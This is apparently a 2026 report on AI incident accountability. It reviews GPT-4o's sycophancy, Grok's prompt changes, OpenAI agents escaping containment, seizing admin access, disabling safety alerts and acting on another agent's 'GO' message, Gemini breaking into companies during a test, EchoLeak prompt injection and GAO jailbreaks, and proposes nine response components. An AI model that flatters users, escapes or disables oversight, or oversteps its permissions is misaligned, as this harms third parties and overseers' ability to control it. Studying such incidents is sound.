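On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

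The software developer Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, "relatively thin". He much preferred the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), and compared it to a good report on a computer outage.

The second post deserves the praise. In it, OpenAI explained that for this update it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores it uses to reward a model's answers in training. People tend to like answers that agree with them. The company's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked helpful alone, had together weakened the main score that limited flattery.

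It also went through the checks that should have caught the problem:

| Check before release | What happened |
|---|---|
| Standard automated tests | Results looked good, but the tests were not broad or deep enough to detect flattery |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off |
| A specific test for flattery | OpenAI had none in its release process, although its researchers were studying related problems |

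OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts and later admitted that this "was the wrong call". Companies rarely name a management decision as a cause in their public statements after an AI failure, but OpenAI did so within a week of the release.

OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery to its release process, to block a release over a model's behaviour even if users liked it, and to describe known limitations when it announces an update. Outsiders can easily check only the last of these promises, and they will normally never hear about it if the company blocks a flattering model.

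The post also contains no measurement of flattery for either the faulty version or its replacement. Users could tell that the worst of the flattery had gone, but not whether a later model flattered people half as much as the April version or just as much in a subtler way. That comparison requires a score for the April version, which had to be tested before it was replaced, after only about three days in full use.

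User ratings can't show whether a model's flattery has been fixed, because they were part of the cause. A model that flatters people less may well get fewer thumbs up, so a successful fix could look like a decline in quality.

### Grok's instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has blamed failures of its Grok chatbot on changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. In February 2025 users found that the prompt shielded Musk and Donald Trump from being called leading sources of misinformation. xAI said that an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI was responsible, and took the instruction out.

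On 14 May, Grok began answering unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics, with remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, in a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025).

xAI restored Grok's earlier prompt after an unauthorized modification caused the chatbot to keep talking about "white genocide". According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the company also promised to publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could comment on every change, to stop employees from altering them without a review, and to have a team watch for bad answers around the clock.

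xAI promised a stricter review three months after it had blamed the February change on one employee. In February, it had removed the bad instruction without fixing the process that let somebody write it. If it had fixed that process then, the May change should have been much harder to make.

xAI may also have been steering Grok by means other than the prompt, such as further training. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April in which Grok still avoided its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI had removed the February instruction and said the prompt had not changed since. An xAI engineer replied "Good point" when someone asked for openness about those other methods too.

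On 15 May, Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that the altered prompt could have caused this, because it reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream accounts. When The Decoder reported again on 19 May, xAI had not said whether the prompt was the cause. Two days later Grok was answering questions on both topics from mainstream academic sources, which is encouraging but shows only how it behaved that week.

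Grok failed publicly again in July 2025 and January 2026, so fixing the prompt was not enough to prevent further failures. These failures don't prove that xAI broke its promise about reviews, because what Grok writes depends on more than the prompt.

xAI gave a far shorter explanation than OpenAI had, but it offered more in one respect, because anyone can read a published prompt and compare it with the next version. Readers still have to trust that Grok is using the published prompt, and the prompt reveals nothing about training.

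### What a second tester needs

IBM's update shows why a fix should be measured with the same test that found the problem. The company ran its own version of the Gender Shades audit on its updated software and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Raji got 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, while the auditors counted every answer for a face the software detected. Neither figure is false, but only the auditors' can be compared with the 34.7% from 2017. A customer who read only IBM's announcement would have thought the error rate was about a fifth of what the original method showed.

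To measure a fix, a tester needs a score from before the repair and the exact rules that produced it. If the company doesn't publish them, an outsider has to record them while the faulty version is still running, as the auditors did with facial analysis and somebody could have done with GPT-4o.

The tester also needs access to the product. The companies sold their software to any developer, so Buolamwini and Raji could run the second test without needing permission. Anyone can also test a public chatbot, within its terms of use. But many of OpenAI's incidents in 2026 came from unreleased models and internal tests, and only the company can repeat those conditions.

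A company can train its product to pass a published test. The auditors had not shared their photos with anyone before the second test, but their paper explained how to assemble a similar set from parliamentary websites. The named companies might therefore have improved more on pictures like those than on the photos their customers take. A careful tester would rerun the original photos to measure the change, then add a new set that no company could have prepared for.

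## What must a credible substantive response contain?

A credible substantive response needs more than a well-tested repair, because a company can fix a fault, test the fix properly and still never tell the people it harmed. Each of the nine components below has a precedent in AI or another field, but the combined list is this report's own, and no regulator or standards body has adopted it.

1. Prompt notice to those harmed. The University of Michigan's hospitals told patients about medical errors instead of waiting for them to find out.
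2. A dated account that separates what the company knows from what it doesn't. OpenAI added dated updates to its first announcement of the Hugging Face attack, so readers could see what had changed.
3. The extent of the failure, and how the company searched for it. METR and Redwood Research sampled the agents' messages to estimate how much evidence they were missing.
4. Causes in training, testing and management, including missed warnings. Macrae's study of the Uber crash found organisational sources of risk as well as technological ones.
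5. Evidence that outsiders can check. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list the records that developers should keep for investigators.
6. Remedies with an owner, a date and a test. Buolamwini and Raji provided the model for the test when they ran the same faces through updated software. The owner and the date are additions, because nobody can be late with a promise that has neither.
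7. Conditions for pausing and resuming. Security advisers in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) recommend deciding in advance when an agent's behaviour counts as an incident, and investigating before restoring its access.
8. Redress. Michigan's hospitals offered compensation where they judged themselves at fault.
9. Later reports on recurrence. American mining companies have to include their safety records in their regular financial reports.

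The pharmacy chain whose chatbot recommended a dangerous dose could meet all nine in plain words:

| Component | Question to ask | Wording that passes | Wording that only reassures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | When did each victim hear, and what could they do about it? | "On 10 March we told all 212 customers what the assistant had got wrong and gave them a doctor's number." | "We are in touch with those affected." |
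| Dated account | What did the company know on which date, and what does it still not know? | "As of 12 March we know when the fault began. We do not know why the assistant guessed instead of declining to answer." | "We have a clear understanding of the issue." |
| Extent | Where did the company look for more cases, and how many might it have missed? | "We searched every chat from 3 to 9 March. Pharmacists then read 500 that the search had passed over and found no more wrong doses." | "This affected a small number of customers." |
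| Causes | What made the failure possible, and who saw a warning? | "Staff skipped the dosage test because the release was late. A pharmacist reported a wrong dose on 5 March, and her manager took no action." | "A technical error led to some inaccurate answers." |
| Evidence | What could an outsider use to prove the company wrong? | "Anyone can run our test questions. A university team has the full logs and will publish its own findings." | "Independent experts have validated our conclusions." |
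| Remedies | Who must finish each repair, by when, and what result would show that it failed? | "From 1 April the head of pharmacy will block any release that gets one test question wrong." | "We have strengthened our safeguards." |
| Pausing and resuming | What would make the company switch the system off, and what must happen before it goes back on? | "One wrong dose switches off all medicine answers until the assistant passes the full test again." | "We will resume when we are confident that it is safe." |
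| Redress | What did the company offer, and on what terms? | "We will pay the medical costs of anyone who followed a wrong dose. Nobody has to keep quiet in return." | "Our thoughts are with the customer and her family." |
| Recurrence | Has it happened again, and how would the company know? | "Every three months for a year we will publish the number of wrong doses, counted the same way." | "We are committed to continuous improvement." |

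Real statements often fall between the two columns. Irregular, the Israeli security firm that was testing Gemini when the model broke into three companies, said that "all known issues on our end were remedied and resolved weeks ago", according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). This gives an owner and a rough date for the fix. But a reader can't tell what Irregular changed, and "known" excludes any issues it hasn't looked for.

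OpenAI did better in October, when it described how teams of its agents had tried to escape its research systems before it resumed training. It admitted that the agents had found ways out, which it had since closed. It also said it knew of no way to get online that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. That claim is useful because someone could prove it false, though "trivially" doesn't rule out a route that takes some effort.

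### Kinds of cause, and the records that reveal them

Causes are hard to report well because an agent's failure usually has several. Ezell and colleagues sort them into three kinds:

- System factors stay the same wherever people use the agent. They include its training data, the way the developer rewarded it, its standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to its tools.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular task, such as an unclear request, a tool with too many permissions or a web page with hidden commands.
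- Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. The term describes behaviour and doesn't assume that the agent has a human-like mind.

The Hugging Face attack had causes of all three kinds, plus one that fits none of them:

| Kind of cause | Example from the attack | Records an investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training had rewarded agents for probing systems they were not supposed to use | Training records, and a log of changes to each model version |
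| Contextual | Many tasks had no known solution, and the agents could leave one another messages in a shared software store | Prompts, tool permissions and everything the agents read |
| Cognitive | An agent mistook another agent's message for permission | The agent's written reasoning and actions, with times |
| Management | On-call staff let a hacking test continue after the alert of 27 June | Staff messages, and a record of who decided |

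The management row is an addition to Ezell and colleagues' framework. They borrow from an aviation method that begins with the organisation and its supervisors, but their three categories centre on the agent, its development and its surroundings. A company could fill in all three thoroughly without explaining why nobody stopped the test.

A credible response usually has to address more than one cause. According to OpenAI, an agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems when it noted that its task was to attack a test target, not Hugging Face, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. A developer who looked only at that moment would teach its agents to distrust messages from unknown senders. OpenAI is doing that, which seems sensible, but it would also need to fix the training that rewarded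 break-ins.

EchoLeak was a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public advisories whether Copilot had failed to recognise the commands as malicious or had recognised them and obeyed anyway. Those faults need different fixes, so outsiders can't judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

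One proposal separates what a company publishes from what it keeps. The published incident report would include the exact model version, the tools the agent had, and activity logs with the sensitive parts removed. The developer would keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and its supporting software, the change logs, and a secure way to run the same version again, and would make these available to investigators on request.

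This works only if the logs still exist. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored prompts and answers for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. OpenAI discovered some of its June 2026 incidents in August or September. By then, a company that deleted everything after 30 days would have had no logs of those incidents to examine. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage where a failure is more likely or could do more harm, for example when an agent can spend a user's money.

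Even complete logs can be misleading, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer. Ezell and colleagues also cite research by Baker and others, who found that punishing a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the cheating. If a company reports fewer alerts from a monitor of this reasoning, it should therefore say whether it trained the model against that monitor. It's fair to ask this of OpenAI, which plans to expand both its monitoring and its training against misbehaviour.

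### OpenAI and Google against the list

These assessments use the public record as of late 2026. If the record doesn't show that a company met a component, the component counts as not met when it requires publishing something, and as unknown when the company could have met it privately, such as by paying a victim.

| Component | OpenAI on Hugging Face | Google on Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Partly met: it told Hugging Face the day it found the link, but gave no dates for telling the owners of other accounts its agents had used | Partly met: it says the three companies know, but not when they learnt |
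| Dated account | Met: dated updates, and a timeline to the minute | Not met: it confirmed a newspaper's story about seven weeks after Irregular told it |
| Extent | Partly met: it counted 41 servers and four private code repositories, but not how many cases its search of older runs might have missed | Partly met: three companies, with no word on how anyone searched for more |
| Causes | Partly met: strong on training and testing, weak on why staff let the tests continue | Partly met: an accidental internet connection explains the route, but not why the model broke in |
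| Evidence | Partly met: METR and Redwood examined about 1,300 transcripts but could not run the main model | Not met: no logs, and no known outside review |
| Remedies | Partly met: a 30-minute rule and required monitoring, but no named owners and few dates | Not met: Irregular changed its tests, but neither company says how |
| Pausing and resuming | Partly met: a time limit for severe alerts, but no measurable condition for restarting training | Unknown: Google has not said whether it paused any tests |
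| Redress | Unknown: its technical report mentions no compensation | Unknown |
| Recurrence | Partly met: a public log of later failures, which California says is incomplete | Unknown: a follow-up may still come |

OpenAI's best evidence for a remedy is a comparison it made after the attack. It found that using the instructions and software it provides for ChatGPT customers in the same hacking test could reduce its models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This measures the right behavior before and after the change, but OpenAI did the measuring itself and called similar experiments preliminary in its technical report. It also deliberately leaves some protections off when testing how well a model can hack, so the result doesn't show that such tests are now safe.

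IANS quotes one of its advisers, Jake Williams, who argues that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI's security team knew agents were exploiting the software store and didn't add monitoring to catch them doing it again. He calls this "nothing short of negligence". No court has found negligence, and the team did rebuild the store and block the routes it had found. But Williams is right that blocking known routes was a poor substitute for monitoring agents that had just shown they could find new ones.

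OpenAI's conditions for resuming training became somewhat clearer in the autumn. It restarted on 1 October, eleven days into what KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* calls its second pause in three months, and later described the escape tests it had run first. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this. Two days after training resumed, one of OpenAI's agents switched off safety alerts.

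Google's response was less substantial, but it also had less harm to address. Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini took no information from the three companies. A spokesperson said in Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* that Google had also told the authorities. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google saw no need for a public announcement because the model had done no damage.

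That would be a decent reason not to write 37 pages, but it is a weak reason to publish nothing, since Gemini stopped only after it had got in. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said the model thought the websites were part of its test. This is easy to believe in the case where Gemini guessed a password, because the real company had the same name as the fictional one in the test. In the other two cases, Gemini found login details for different companies in public repositories and used them, and Google has not explained why those looked like part of the test too.

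Google did not class Gemini's behaviour as misalignment, because the model stopped each time, according to Telecom Talk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic's Claude did not stop when it realised the companies were real. If that's right, Google may have trained its model better to stop, and other developers would like to know how. Publishing the relevant logs would let outsiders check the claim and could well improve Google's reputation.

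Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular told the four affected laboratories in late July that its tests had the same problem. A joint account would have been more useful than four separate ones, because readers could have compared what each model did once it reached the internet.

### Why a total score would mislead

Any scores based on the table would depend heavily on facts that nobody outside the companies has. Suppose a company gets two points for each component it met and one for each it partly met, out of 18. If unknowns count as zero, OpenAI gets 9 and Google 3. If every unknown turned out to be a success, OpenAI would get 11 and Google 9.

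Leaving the unknowns out of the average would be worse, because a company could then raise its average by keeping quiet about whatever it did badly. A thorough report also gives readers more to criticise. For example, OpenAI disclosed that its on-call staff had let a test continue, so readers can see that it left out the staff's reasons.

Meeting one component doesn't make up for missing another. If the pharmacy chain published an excellent technical report but never contacted the 212 customers, it would score eight out of nine on this list while some of those customers kept taking the wrong dose. "Partly met" also covers both OpenAI's long analysis of its training and Google's single sentence about an internet connection, so adding up the ratings would lose the most useful information in the table.

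### Attackers, early mistakes, privacy and small firms

Publishing how a system failed can help someone make it fail again. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, faced this problem after testing Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. In under 12 hours of testing on each, its investigators got past the safeguards and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the GAO published this result but withheld the prompts and methods. The GAO also didn't name the platforms in the detailed findings, because it had run too few trials to compare them and naming them would have encouraged readers to rank them.

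A company can withhold the details of a jailbreak, provided it says what it has withheld and lets a trusted investigator see it. With a software flaw, it can usually wait for a patch and then publish the details. OpenAI reported the flaws in its software repository to the developer, JFrog, and helped check the patches.

Waiting can be dangerous too. While running escape tests before it resumed training, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The cause had been fixed in Brotli's source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but updated versions came out only after OpenAI reported the flaw. Companies can also publish advice for defenders without helping attackers much. Jessica Hebenstreit, another IANS adviser, criticises OpenAI for telling defenders to learn from the attack without saying what they should do.

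Early findings may be wrong, as companies' lawyers often warn, so a company should date each version of its account and leave the old ones visible. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that OpenAI revised its account several times, and argues that changing it silently would have been the real failure. One update said that Astra, OpenAI's next model, was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI disclosed that another model from Astra's family had seized administrator access inside OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, in an episode separate from that attack. The two statements are compatible, but readers need both, with their dates, to understand how models closely related to Astra had behaved.

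Privacy limits what a company can publish more than what it can investigate. Ezell and colleagues recommend removing personal details from published logs and replacing users' names with anonymous identifiers in stored logs. Judge Corley similarly allowed limited redactions in the Tumbler Ridge chats. But a full investigation may be impossible when a business customer's contract forbids the developer to store anything, so Ezell and colleagues suggest restricting who can get such contracts.

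Small firms have the strongest objection to providing all nine components. A pharmacy chain that licenses its chatbot can't examine how the developer trained the model, and it may have only one engineer. It can still switch the chatbot off, save the logs, warn its customers and post a dated page about the failure, none of which takes much expertise. For the rest, it needs a contract that obliges the developer to identify the model version, supply the change log and help find the cause. A few honest paragraphs may then be an adequate response to a wrong answer that hurt nobody. A company that trains its own advanced agents has the staff for all nine components and shouldn't get the same allowance.

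### The first days, month and year

Nobody can produce all nine components in a weekend. A staged version lets a company speak early without pretending to know the cause:

| Stage | What the company should do | What can wait |
|---|---|---|
| First days | Stop or isolate the system; save the logs before anything deletes them; tell those harmed; post what it knows, what it doesn't and when it will next report | The cause, the full count and any judgement about blame |
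| First month | Report the extent and how it searched; give the causes found so far, including missed warnings; name an owner, date and test for each repair; state the conditions for resuming; offer redress; let an outside reviewer in | Firm conclusions about training; details of flaws that nobody has patched |
| First year | Publish the reviewer's findings; repeat the original test; report recurrences every three months; explain any late repair; release withheld details once it is safe | Nothing, unless a court or an unpatched flaw prevents it |

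Each stage is timed from the day the company discovers the failure, though legal deadlines may be shorter. The company should also publish the date the failure began. Otherwise, a company that took three months to notice an intrusion could appear as prompt as one that noticed in an hour.

OpenAI roughly kept to the first two stages, and published its technical report 36 days after publicly admitting its part. It had trouble in the third stage, when an agent escaped again in September and, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch failed. OpenAI had said in August that it was still developing tools to halt tests quickly, but gave no date for finishing them. If it had given one, outsiders could have asked in September whether the tools were late or had been delivered and didn't work.
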